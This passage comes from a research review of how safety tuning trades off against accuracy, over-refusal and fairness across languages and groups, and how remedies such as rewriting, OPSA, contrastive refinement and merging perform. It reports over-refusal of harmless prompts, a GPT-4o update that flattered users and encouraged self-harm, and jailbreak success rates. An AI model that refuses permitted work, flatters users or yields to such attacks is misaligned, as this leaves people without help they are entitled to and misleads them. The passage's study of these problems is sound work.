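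The word "cost" can also be misleading. A score of 50% means that the judge had no overall preference, and Gemma's averages are below 50% both in English and in the other languages. The judge therefore usually preferred the safety-tuned version in both cases, though its advantage was smaller outside English. Removing the refusal direction may also have damaged the copy more in some languages than in others. To check, the team repeated the comparison on ordinary prompts that shouldn't trigger safety behaviour. Qwen 2.5's gap disappeared (−0.1), but Gemma's was still 6.2 points, about a third of its original size.

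Refusals explain only part of the remaining gap. Gemma refused 1% of the main OR-Bench prompts in English and 8% in Vietnamese, while the cost rose from 7.5% to 25.7%. Where both versions answered, a second judge most often attributed the preference to practical detail and coverage. A user who gets a less detailed answer in Vietnamese cannot tell that a fuller one was possible.

#### Unequal protection between languages

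Equal cost doesn't guarantee equal protection. The table shows how often the safety-tuned models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | 12.7% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 12.7% | 8.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.7% | 3.5% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 6.7% |

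The drawbacks of safety tuning were almost equal across languages for Llama, but it gave about twice as many unsafe answers in Vietnamese and Arabic as in English. Gemma had the largest difference in drawbacks between languages, though its protection against unsafe answers was fairly even. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen 3's smaller drawbacks outside English to safety training that does not take effect in other languages. Qwen 3's rates of unsafe answers fit that explanation for Korean, but hardly for Chinese, Arabic or Thai.

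#### Training with English safety examples

The same team ran an experiment close to the control that the accuracy studies lacked. They trained two versions of the Qwen 3 8B base model on 60,000 instructions in six languages. One version also got 20,000 ordinary instructions in those languages, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples based on Olmo 3's recipe. The judge preferred the version without safety training in 57.9% of comparisons in English, but in 39.5% to 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai.

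When all the safety examples were in English, English speakers were the ones left worse off. This suggests that the language of the safety data partly determines which group is disadvantaged. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the two sets of 20,000 examples differed in both language and content, and the team trained each version only once.

### When equal refusal is unfair

Khorramrouz and Levy treat any difference in refusal rates between groups as bias. This is reasonable for plainly abusive requests, since a model should refuse them all. But the refusal rates themselves also matter, because a model that insulted every group equally often would show no difference.

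Some differences may be justified. Al Hasan and Biswas note that the same phrase can do more harm to one group than to another. For centuries, people have used the claim that Jews are greedy to justify persecuting them, while the same claim about Taoists has no comparable history. If a model can't judge every borderline request correctly, there is a case for making it more cautious where a mistake would do more harm.

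The argument against this extra caution is that much of the harm it does falls on members of the group. Someone who wants help with a speech about their Jewish heritage gains little from a model that refuses one in six harmless messages on the subject. A developer who accepts the case for extra caution would still need to measure separately how many harmless requests and how many abusive ones it makes the model refuse.

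Equal *overall* refusal rates are a poor goal even if every phrase is equally harmful. Suppose that 20% of the requests mentioning group A are abusive, compared with 5% of those mentioning group B. A perfect model would refuse 20% of the requests about group A and 5% of those about group B. A model that refused 10% for both groups would have to comply with half of the abuse aimed at group A and refuse about one in 19 harmless requests about group B.

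Treating groups identically can also produce wrong answers. *DART* (2026) calls it "false equality" when a model answers a question but denies a real difference between groups. For example, sickle-cell disease is more common among people of African descent, and a model tuned to avoid sounding prejudiced could mislead a patient by denying this. Tests of over-refusal don't catch such errors because the model answers the question.

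BBQ raises the same problem, since some of its stereotypes correspond to real averages. Older people are more likely to have trouble hearing, and a model should say so when a user asks about hearing loss and age. But if a story includes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old and gives no information about their hearing, the average doesn't show which of them misheard a question, so the right answer is still "unknown".

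## Why does tuning for one property change another, and which remedies work?

Tuning for one property changes others because a language model uses the same parameters for everything it does. An update that makes refusals more likely also slightly changes how the model solves equations. Researchers have proposed four more specific causes, each with a matching remedy: training text unlike the model's own writing, internal parts that serve two purposes, refusals that spread to similar requests, and rewards that leave out something developers want. The best remedies prevent most of the accuracy loss on mathematics and science, but the tuned models still refuse more harmless requests than before tuning.

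A remedy also tests the cause it addresses, provided that it changes nothing else. Few of the experiments below are that clean.

### Training text unlike the model's own

Safety examples usually come from people or another model. They teach a model to refuse, but also teach it unfamiliar wording and ways of reasoning, which may disturb skills it already has. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests this idea by having the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words before training. A filter restores the original text if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task. Training then proceeds as usual.

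The team applied this to s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the main model in *Safety Tax*, with three public datasets of about 1,000 examples each. DirectRefusal is the short-refusal dataset from *Safety Tax*. Accuracy is the average score on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Safety examples | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
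|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

The paper's headline gains of 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for R1-ACT are in percentage points. These gains are large, but STAR-1 gained only 3.4 points, and all three models ended up 9 to 16 points less accurate than the starting model. In the 32-billion-parameter version, DirectRefusal cut accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0%, but with rewriting, accuracy fell only to 60.1%.

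These gains don't show that unfamiliar style was the cause. DirectRefusal repeats the same reasoning in every example, and R1-ACT follows a fixed three-step pattern. Rewriting breaks up that repetition, so the models may have benefited from more varied text, whoever wrote it. Rewriting the examples with a different model would separate the two explanations.

The team's second argument rests on a correlation. As they trained on more of the original refusals, the tuned model's answers to mathematics problems became less like the starting model's, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they fixed the total at 600 examples and raised the share of rewritten ones from none to all, the answers became more like the starting model's, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. But this compares the models' answers after training, not the training examples. A model that gets more problems wrong, or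 refuses more of them, will write different answers for that reason alone.

Refusals probably explain part of the loss. The paper attributes the low overlap in wording to models repeating memorised phrases such as "I should not answer this question". After training on the original R1-ACT text, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10%. A score that low suggests the model often gave no usable answer, either because it refused or because it ran out of tokens.

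Rewriting worked best when combined with a form of LoRA. That model gave 98.7% safe answers, and its accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the starting model's. The comparison run, which used the original text, is hard to interpret because its scores on all three safety tests are identical to the starting model's. Either the training had no effect or someone copied the wrong figures. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not have this problem when they used LoRA with the same refusals.

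Teaching a model to refuse takes very little data. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%. The paper concludes that safety training activates knowledge the model already has. That may be right, but the ten examples also made the model refuse about 48% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from none. Much of the gain could therefore come from the model becoming more likely to refuse anything suspicious. Including harmless examples in training reduced these unnecessary refusals. A model trained on the full R1-ACT set, which includes some harmless examples, refused 19% of the harmless prompts, compared with 56% after training on ten of the set's harmful requests.

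#### Learning from its own attempts

Unfamiliar training text does not seem to be the only reason safety tuning reduces accuracy. ThinkSafe trains a model on safety examples the model wrote itself, which should avoid that problem. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the ThinkSafe recipe with all parameters updated, and it still reduced accuracy in all five of their models.

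They suspect that the remaining loss comes from making the model imitate a fixed answer, even one it wrote earlier. Their alternative, OPSA, works as follows:

1. The model in training writes a fresh answer to a request.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the same request with an extra instruction, which tells it to refuse if the request is harmful and to help if it is harmless.
3. At each word of the fresh answer, training moves the model's next-word probabilities towards those of the frozen copy.

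The quantity to minimise is

L = Σₜ D(p_copy(· | c, q, y₁…yₜ₋₁), p_model(· | q, y₁…yₜ₋₁)),

where q is the request, c the extra instruction, y the model's own answer, and D a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Where the two already agree, the model has almost nothing to learn. In 500 harmful examples, they disagreed most in the first ten tokens, where a model either begins to refuse or begins to comply, and the difference faded after about 30 tokens. Ordinary imitation gives every word of a refusal the same weight.

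The table averages the results for five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain (another model's answers) | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe (the model's own answers, fixed) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| OPSA (the model's fresh answers) | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

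Models trained on their own fixed answers were much safer than those trained on another model's, but only a point more accurate. With OPSA, average accuracy barely fell, partly because coding scores rose. On the three mathematics and science tests, it fell by an average of 2.1 points. Refusals of harmless prompts rose tenfold, and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model refused 21% of the prompts in one harmless set.

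Unlike ThinkSafe, OPSA uses fresh answers and matches whole sets of probabilities instead of single words. Either change could explain the improvement. Matching probabilities on fixed answers would show how much using fresh answers matters.

OPSA protects best against attacks on the opening words of an answer, as expected from its design. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt, three of the five models did worse with OPSA than with ThinkSafe. Average success rates can also mislead. Attempts using human-written jailbreak templates succeeded only 0.7% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, but at least one template worked for 61.6% of the 159 harmful tasks.

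### Parts of the network that serve two purposes

Another explanation is that refusals and factual errors depend on some of the same parts of the network. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* studies this in Llama 3 8B by pushing the model's internal activity towards truthful answers at several strengths, then measuring truthfulness and how often harmful requests succeeded on two tests.

| Strength of the push | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Harmful requests that succeeded, AdvBench | Same, StrongReject |
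|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

No steering setting gave a substantial gain in truthfulness without a large loss of safety. Mild steering barely affected either property. At strength 3, truthfulness was about 6 points above its starting value, but at least a quarter of the harmful requests succeeded. At strength 5, most of them succeeded.

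The table shows a trade-off, but it is weaker evidence that truth and refusal are specifically linked. Pushing a network hard in any direction can disrupt it, and refusals may be easy to disrupt. Pushing equally hard in an unrelated direction would test this explanation.

The team looked for the link in the model's attention heads, the components that let it draw on earlier words when choosing the next one. They switched off one head at a time and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. With P for the normal probability and P₋ for the probability without the head, the head's score is

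C = [log P(wrong) − log P₋(wrong)] − [log P(right) − log P₋(right)].

A positive C means the head favours the false answer. The team used the same kind of score to find heads that favour refusing a harmful request, and some heads were in both groups. Switching off 20 of these shared heads made more harmful requests succeed.

That result confirms that the 20 heads support refusals, but switching off any 20 refusal heads might have had the same effect. The fact that these heads are shared would matter only if making the model more truthful weakened them more than other refusal heads. The experiments show that making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals. They do not establish the reverse effect suggested in the paper's conclusion, that training a model to refuse makes it less truthful.

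Reasoning may interfere with refusals in a similar way. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning-related activity interacts with safety signals inside a model. This could help explain why reasoning training often makes models less safe.

#### Protecting refusals during other training

If refusals share components with other abilities, a developer can try to keep new training from changing the refusal signals. The team first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity of the shared attention heads into many simpler features. They discarded features linked to false answers and kept those linked to refusals.

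Training normally follows the gradient, a list of how much the error would change with each parameter. The remedy removes the part that would alter the refusal features:

g′ = g − Π(g),

where g is the gradient and Π(g) is its component along the refusal directions. In a toy model with two parameters, where refusal depends only on the first, a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The model can still learn, but only through the second parameter.

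To test the method, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions. They then repeated the run after adding harmful requests and harmful answers equal to 10% of the original training set.

| Training method | Accuracy | Harmful requests that succeeded, AdvBench | Accuracy, harmful data added | Harmful requests that succeeded, harmful data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% | – | – |
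| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7% | 9.2% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 75.4% | 55.2% |
| Protected refusal features | 75.1% | 0.6% | 73.6% | 4.0% |

The method improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by about 6 points, and LoRA alone improved it more. The paper reports a 19-point gain because it miscalculates the average for ordinary fine-tuning as 56.2%, when the seven scores average 68.7%. The method's main benefit appears with the harmful data, where it kept nearly all of the model's refusals, though its accuracy was about 2 points lower than LoRA's.

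Truthfulness improved only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.5% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The main tests also do not measure over-refusal, so a model that had become more likely to refuse anything suspicious would have scored just as well on safety.

### Refusals that spread to similar requests

Over-refusal has a more direct explanation. Training a model to refuse one request changes its response to others, and the change is largest for requests that the model processes in a similar way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* expresses this as

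ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where x is a harmful request in the training data, x′ is some other request, and K is their similarity. To calculate K, the team measured how each parameter affects the model's scores for the first word of its answer, once for x and once for x′, and multiplied the two sets of effects together. K is large when the same parameters matter for both.

Suppose one training step makes a model 10 percentage points more likely to refuse "How do I kill a person?" The step also makes the model more likely to refuse other requests, roughly in proportion to their similarity to that one, on a scale where a request's similarity to itself is 1. If "How do I kill a Python process?" has a similarity of 0.8, the model becomes about 8 points more likely to refuse it. For a question about hurricanes with a similarity of 0.1, the increase is about 1 point. These figures are invented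 for illustration.

The team measured K on 25 harmful, 25 suspicious-looking and 25 ordinary prompts. The harmful and suspicious-looking prompts were highly similar throughout safety tuning. Ordinary tuning therefore taught the models to refuse without teaching them to distinguish harmful prompts from suspicious-looking ones.

Contrastive refinement adds a stage before safety tuning to reduce this similarity. The team trained a middle layer of the network to represent 250 harmless prompts from XSTest differently from 500 harmful ones, with a stronger training signal for pairs that were hard to separate. They kept the later layers frozen during this stage, then ran standard safety tuning with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals.

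The table shows the share of OR-Bench's 1,319 hard but harmless prompts that each model answered. For the middle version, the team added the XSTest prompts, with helpful answers, to the ordinary training data.

| Model | Answered, standard tuning | Answered, prompts added to the data | Answered, contrastive refinement | Safe answers, standard tuning | Safe answers, contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
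| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

This is good evidence for the proposed cause. Both remedies used the same XSTest prompts, but contrastive refinement helped much more than adding the prompts to the training data. Safety fell by at most 2 points, whereas models that had only become less ready to refuse would have given many more harmful answers. The models therefore mostly became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Gains on XSTest were also large, but they are weaker evidence because the training used those prompts.

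The mathematical argument for the method proves only that separating the representations lowers an upper limit on K, and K can stay the same even if that limit falls. The team's direct measurements, which show that the similarity did fall, are more convincing.

Contrastive refinement has drawbacks too. It lowered Llama 3 8B's scores by 2 to 6 points on each of five knowledge tests. A judge preferred the refined model's answers to the standard version's 46% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. The team also counted refusals by searching for set phrases, and Jordan's results showed that this method can greatly overcount or undercount them.

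### Rewards that leave something out

A model trained by reinforcement learning improves at whatever its reward measures. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer answers that agree with them, preference training will reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Li and colleagues suspected a similar cause when training on their helpfulness data made models endorse more stereotypes.

The reward matters for refusals too: the Qwen team's safety-only reward led to far more of them than its mixed reward did.

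*SAVeR²* takes this further by replacing a single safety score with four. GPT-4o grades each answer to a harmful request, using written guidance, and the total reward is

R = R_reasoning + R_harmless + R_consistent + R_useful.

The four parts score whether the model's reasoning considers the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the answer is consistent with the reasoning, and whether a refusal offers safe advice. At the same time, the model trains on mathematics and coding problems, with rewards for correct solutions.

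The method also adjusts the gradient when safety and reasoning conflict. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for reasoning. If their inner product g_s · g_r is negative, a small step that improves safety will make reasoning worse. The method then replaces g_s with

g_s′ = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] · g_r.

For example, if g_s = (−1, 2) and g_r = (1, 0), the inner product is −1 and the safety gradient becomes (0, 2). If g_s were (1, 2), the gradients wouldn't conflict and the formula would leave g_s unchanged. This guarantee holds only for very small steps, and larger ones can still damage reasoning.

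The table shows results for a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. General ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Training | General ability | Safe answers, WildJailbreak | Safe-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 53.2% | 24.6% |
| Imitating STAR-1 examples | 61.5% | 89.6% | 45.4% |
| One safety reward (GRPO) | 61.8% | 99.2% | 27.3% |
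| One safety reward (PPO) | 62.1% | 98.4% | 46.0% |
| Four rewards and gradient adjustment | 64.8% | 98.4% | 77.9% |

Reinforcement learning with a single reward matched the full method on jailbreaks and lowered general ability by only about 3 to 4 points. Using four rewards helped most clearly on the safe-reasoning score, which one of them trains for almost directly. Removing the gradient adjustment lowered MATH-500 from 93.1% to 90.6% and the coding test LiveCodeBench from 33.7% to 32.5%. Even the full method scored 6 points below the starting model on LiveCodeBench, so the paper's claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is too strong.

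Over-refusal is the larger problem. The starting model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts across three tests, and the safety-tuned version refused 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training, with rewards for recognising and answering them, reduced this to 22.3% but lowered the safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%. One of the three tests comes from the same collection as the added prompts. The safety scores in the paper's main comparison match those of the version trained without harmless prompts, which refused 47.7% of the harmless test prompts.

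The team also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model in any of these experiments. Its safe-reasoning score rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. None of the four rewards measures whether a model gives in to a mistaken user, so the method is still untested as a remedy for excessive agreement.

### Merging models, and a direct comparison of remedies

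An older remedy avoids balancing several aims during training. In model merging, a developer trains separate copies of a model for different properties, then combines their parameters:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_helpful + λ · θ_harmless.

With λ = 0.5, each parameter of the merged model is the average of its values in the two copies. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes λ as a way to choose a point on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. It also warns that the safety of merged models may vary with their capability.

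*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing the training data, and found that merging was generally better at balancing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The paper's own merging method gives more weight to unusually large parameter changes, on the theory that small ones are mostly noise. It improved on mixing by 2% to 5% and on other merging methods by 1% to 3%. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers to restore safety after fine-tuning, and reports a smaller loss of usefulness than when all layers are merged.

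Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested merging and other remedies on the same models. Their own remedy uses 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones to find the directions of parameter change that would affect each. It then removes those directions from every safety update. Unlike the method in *SAVeR²*, it does this even when the aims don't conflict.

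The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after instruction tuning and then DPO on 10,000 safety examples. The jailbreak score is the average over two attacks, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. AdvGLUE measures accuracy on sentences altered to mislead the model.

| Training | Jailbreak resistance | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
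| None | 56.6% | 1.9% | 67.3% | 46.3% |
| Safety tuning | 99.9% | 0.3% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| … merged with the starting model | 83.3% | 1.0% | 62.1% | 43.7% |
| … with LoRA | 99.9% | 0.1% | 16.8% | 26.3% |
| … with general examples mixed in | 75.7% | 4.1% | 59.2% | 44.7% |
| … with protected directions | 94.5% | 3.3% | 57.7% | 43.7% |

Merging restored most of the lost usefulness but erased over a third of the safety gain, as expected when averaging a safe model with a less safe one. Mixing in general examples erased more than half of the safety gain. Protecting the two directions kept most of the usefulness and most of the safety gain, though instruction-following was still almost 10 points below the starting model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, protecting the directions beat merging on both jailbreak resistance and instruction-following.

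LoRA did worst in Sun and colleagues' tests, although it worked well for Xue and Mirzasoleiman. This may be because Sun and colleagues used ordinary instruction-tuned models, for which Xue and Mirzasoleiman found no advantage from LoRA either. Sun and colleagues also trained LoRA with a learning rate 100 times higher than the one they used for the full network. Developers often use a higher rate for LoRA, but a lower rate might have done less damage.

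A smaller test on Qwen 2.5 7B provides the strongest evidence that conflicting updates cause some of the loss. After DPO, accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 3.3% to 1.6%. Protecting only the helpfulness direction raised it to 1.9%, while protecting only the truthfulness direction raised it to 3.2%. When the team calculated the directions once and never updated them, accuracy was 1.5%. The benefit therefore depended on protecting the right directions. However, the test is narrow because accuracy was so low, and it would be worth repeating with easier questions.

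The paper's summary score calls for caution because it averages relative changes over ten tests. The rise on SimpleQA from 1.9% to 3.3% counts as a 73% improvement, while the drop of nearly 10 points on IFEval counts as a 14% loss. The "Stereotype" test measures how often the model refuses prejudiced requests, so it reflects safety more than equal treatment. The XSTest results don't measure over-refusal because the team used only the harmful prompts.

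### Is the trade-off a law?

For mathematics and science, the trade-off seems to result from crude methods. Learning to refuse requests for help with a weapon doesn't require a model to get worse at algebra, and a model can easily distinguish the two kinds of request. The loss also varies too much to follow a fixed law. Training on the STAR-1 examples lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 2.4 points in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 27 points in s1.1-7B, which is about the same size. The two teams used different training settings, which may explain part of the difference.

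Larger models may have more room to learn refusals without losing other skills. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, training on SafeChain lowered the accuracy of Qwen 3 models by 12.7 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 5.1 points at 1.7 billion, with no loss at 8 billion. But s1.1-32B, a larger model, still lost 21 points when trained on short refusals.

Over-refusal is different because part of it follows from the task. Contrastive refinement shows that training can make a model better at recognising harm, but no method can make it perfect, because people with different aims sometimes send identical requests. Suppose that 2% of people who ask about the lethal dose of a painkiller intend harm. Among 1,000 such requests, a model that always answers helps 980 people with good reasons and 20 without. A model that always refuses helps neither group, and one that answers at random half the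 time helps 490 and 10. Better training on the text alone can't change that ratio. A developer can only make this trade-off less severe, by giving the model more information about the user or training it to give partial answers that are useful to most people but of little use for causing harm.

How far the remedies go beyond accuracy and safety is mostly unknown, as the table shows.

| Remedy | Measured | Missing from the main tests | Size of models (parameters) |
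|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting examples in the model's style | Accuracy, safety, jailbreaks | Over-refusal after rewriting, rewording, fairness | 7 and 32 billion |
| Learning from fresh answers (OPSA) | Accuracy, safety, jailbreaks, over-refusal | Rewording, fairness | 0.6 to 8 billion |
| Protecting refusal features | Accuracy, truthfulness, safety | Over-refusal, rewording, fairness | 7 and 8 billion |
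| Contrastive refinement | Over-refusal, safety, knowledge, answer quality | Rewording, fairness | 1.5 to 8 billion |
| Four rewards and gradient adjustment | Accuracy, safety, jailbreaks, over-refusal | Rewording, fairness | 1.5 to 14 billion; a few tests at 671 billion |
| Protecting general abilities | Accuracy, instruction-following, safety, jailbreaks, misleading sentences | Over-refusal, fairness | 0.5 to 8 billion |

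AdvGLUE is the only one of these tests that alters ordinary questions, and it doesn't measure how often the alterations change a model's answers. None of the teams checked whether safety tuning degrades answers more for some groups of users than for others. A remedy that restores average accuracy in English could still leave Vietnamese speakers with less detailed answers, and the published scores wouldn't show the difference.

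## What do open-weight releases show and hide about these trade-offs?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run tests that the developer left out, such as tests of whether rewording a prompt changes the answer or whether the model treats groups fairly. They can rarely find out why a score changed, including whether safety tuning was responsible, because most developers withhold the training data and the checkpoints between stages.

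### What outsiders can do with the weights

A customer of a paid service sends text and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. Someone who has downloaded the weights has more options:

- Compare the base model with the tuned assistant, if the developer has released both. The results on overconfidence and some of those on wording came from such pairs.
- Compare checkpoints from successive training stages, if these are available.
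- Inspect the network's internal activity, or change it and see what happens. Researchers need this access to switch off single attention heads or to read the probabilities behind a refusal.
- Repeat a test on exactly the same model, months or years later.

Rechecking a result is harder with a hosted model, because the company can replace the model at any time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and then went back to an earlier version, after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A researcher who had tested the withdrawn version could not check the result afterwards. With open weights, a paper can name the exact files it used. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on post-training, gives a hash (a code that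 identifies one version of the files) for each checkpoint it uses.

The same weights can produce different scores under different settings. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results at three levels of reasoning effort, which the user sets with a short instruction. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, the larger model scored 50.4% at the low level, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. A tester who ran the original model at the high level and a safety-tuned copy at the low level could blame safety tuning for a 42-point drop caused by the difference in reasoning effort. A repeatable test has to specify the reasoning level, the system prompt, the chat template and the sampling settings as well as the weights.

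### Following a change from stage to stage

Checkpoints show when a score changed. Let m₀ be the score of the base model, and let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the scores after instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Then

m₃ − m₀ = (m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + (m₃ − m₂).

Each bracket is the change during one stage. Researchers used this approach to find that refusals of opinion questions by the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose most during reinforcement learning. Few other model families allow it. These are the series in *Answering in the User's Variety*, all of which anyone can download without asking permission:

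| Model | Parameters | Released checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 | 1 billion | Base, instruction tuning, DPO, partway through reinforcement learning, final |
| Olmo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | Base, instruction tuning, DPO, final |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | Base, instruction tuning, DPO, final |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | Base (from Olmo 3), instruction tuning, DPO, final |
| Tülu 3 | 8 billion | Instruction tuning, DPO, final |
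| Tülu 2 | 7 and 13 billion | Instruction tuning, DPO |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | Base (Mistral 7B), instruction tuning, final |

All but Zephyr come from the Allen Institute for AI, so much of the public evidence on training stages reflects one organisation's methods.

The second bracket in the formula measures the effect of DPO on a model that has already had instruction tuning, and DPO might affect a base model differently. The brackets also don't separate the effect of the safety examples from that of everything else in the same stage. To separate them, a researcher needs the training data and code to run the stage again without the safety examples. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announced the release of the data and code for Olmo 2, along with the training logs.

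Fully open models are not the strongest, however. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model beat other fully open models, including the larger Apertus 70B. But the 7-billion-parameter version trailed the best open-weight models of its size, such as Qwen, in mathematics and coding. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the leading open-weight models in blind comparisons by human raters as of June 2026. They belong to the GLM, MiMo, Kimi, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families, whose developers don't publish their full training data. Most people are therefore likely to choose models that outsiders can study less thoroughly than fully open ones, and a trade-off found in Olmo may be larger or smaller in those models.

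### Safety-tuned and uncensored models as judges of hate speech

Without a series of checkpoints, researchers often compare whatever finished versions they can find. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compares "uncensored" models, which have had little safety tuning, with heavily tuned ones to test whether the uncensored models detect hate speech better. They might plausibly do so, since a model with strong safety training could react to the mere mention of a sensitive group.

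The tuned models were more accurate, but their lead was much larger in Selvaganapathy and Nasim's 2025 preprint than in the version published at a conference in July 2026.

| Version | Safety-tuned models | Uncensored models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 2025 | 78.7% | 64.1% | 14.6 points |
| Published paper, 2026 | 69.0% | 64.1% | 4.9 points |

The tuned models' lead shrank by two thirds, entirely because their own figure was revised down. The later figures should replace the earlier ones, which still circulate. The tuned models still lead, contrary to the usual worry about a safety tax. This may be because hate speech detection is close to what safety tuning teaches. Learning to refuse requests for abuse also trains a model to recognise abuse, but it would not help the model with algebra.

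Selvaganapathy and Nasim also gave the models political personas, which are instructions to answer as a person with particular views. The tuned models' judgements changed less, and the preprint described safety alignment as a "strong ideological anchor". This made the tuned models more robust, because a persona should not affect whether a message is hateful, but a model that resists influence also keeps whatever bias it started with.

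Mainstream models aren't immune to personas either. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) compared how often Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models flagged hate speech under left-wing and right-wing personas. The measure was the odds ratio

OR = [p_L / (1 − p_L)] / [p_R / (1 − p_R)],

where p_L and p_R are the shares of hateful messages that the model flags under each persona. If these were 80% and 70%, for instance, the odds ratio would be 4 / 2.33 ≈ 1.7. In Llama 3.1 8B, the persona mostly made the model flag more or less of everything. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B behaved more like partisans. With a left-wing persona they were more sensitive to hate speech against the left, and with a right-wing persona to hate speech against the right.

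Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that both kinds of model misread irony. The models were also overconfident throughout, so a moderator could not rely on their stated certainty to decide which messages need a human reader. Accuracy also varied with the group a message attacked.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) measures such gaps in eight models tested without a persona. It reports the AUC, the probability that a model rates a random hateful message as more hateful than a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the eight models, the AUC was 0.69 for messages about LGBTQ+ people and 0.67 for Christians, but 0.58 for Black people and 0.57 for women. Because the gap appears in this average, one developer's safety tuning is unlikely to explain it. The messages about some groups may be harder to classify, or the human labels may be less consistent.

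### Why the difference may not come from safety tuning

A tuned model and an uncensored one can differ in their base model, size, instruction data and system prompt. Size alone can matter as much as the effect under study. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Qwen 3 32B had an average AUC of 0.68 and Qwen 3 8B had 0.60, though both come from the same developer and generation.

Even if the uncensored model began as a copy of the tuned one, changing it may have damaged other skills. A comparison of two released models lacks a control copy trained for just as long on material unrelated to safety. The accuracy experiments also lacked this control.

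Likewise, a fairness gap between target groups in a tuned model is weak evidence that tuning contributed to the gap, unless the gap is smaller in an otherwise identical model without that tuning.

Selvaganapathy and Nasim accept this in the published paper, where they say their results are about "censorship-as-deployed" rather than safety alignment in isolation. The study is therefore useful to someone choosing between finished models for moderation, but much less useful to a developer deciding how much safety data to include.

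### What developers keep back

The table shows what four current or recent releases offer to someone who wants to trace a trade-off to its cause.

| Release | Base model | Checkpoints between stages | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
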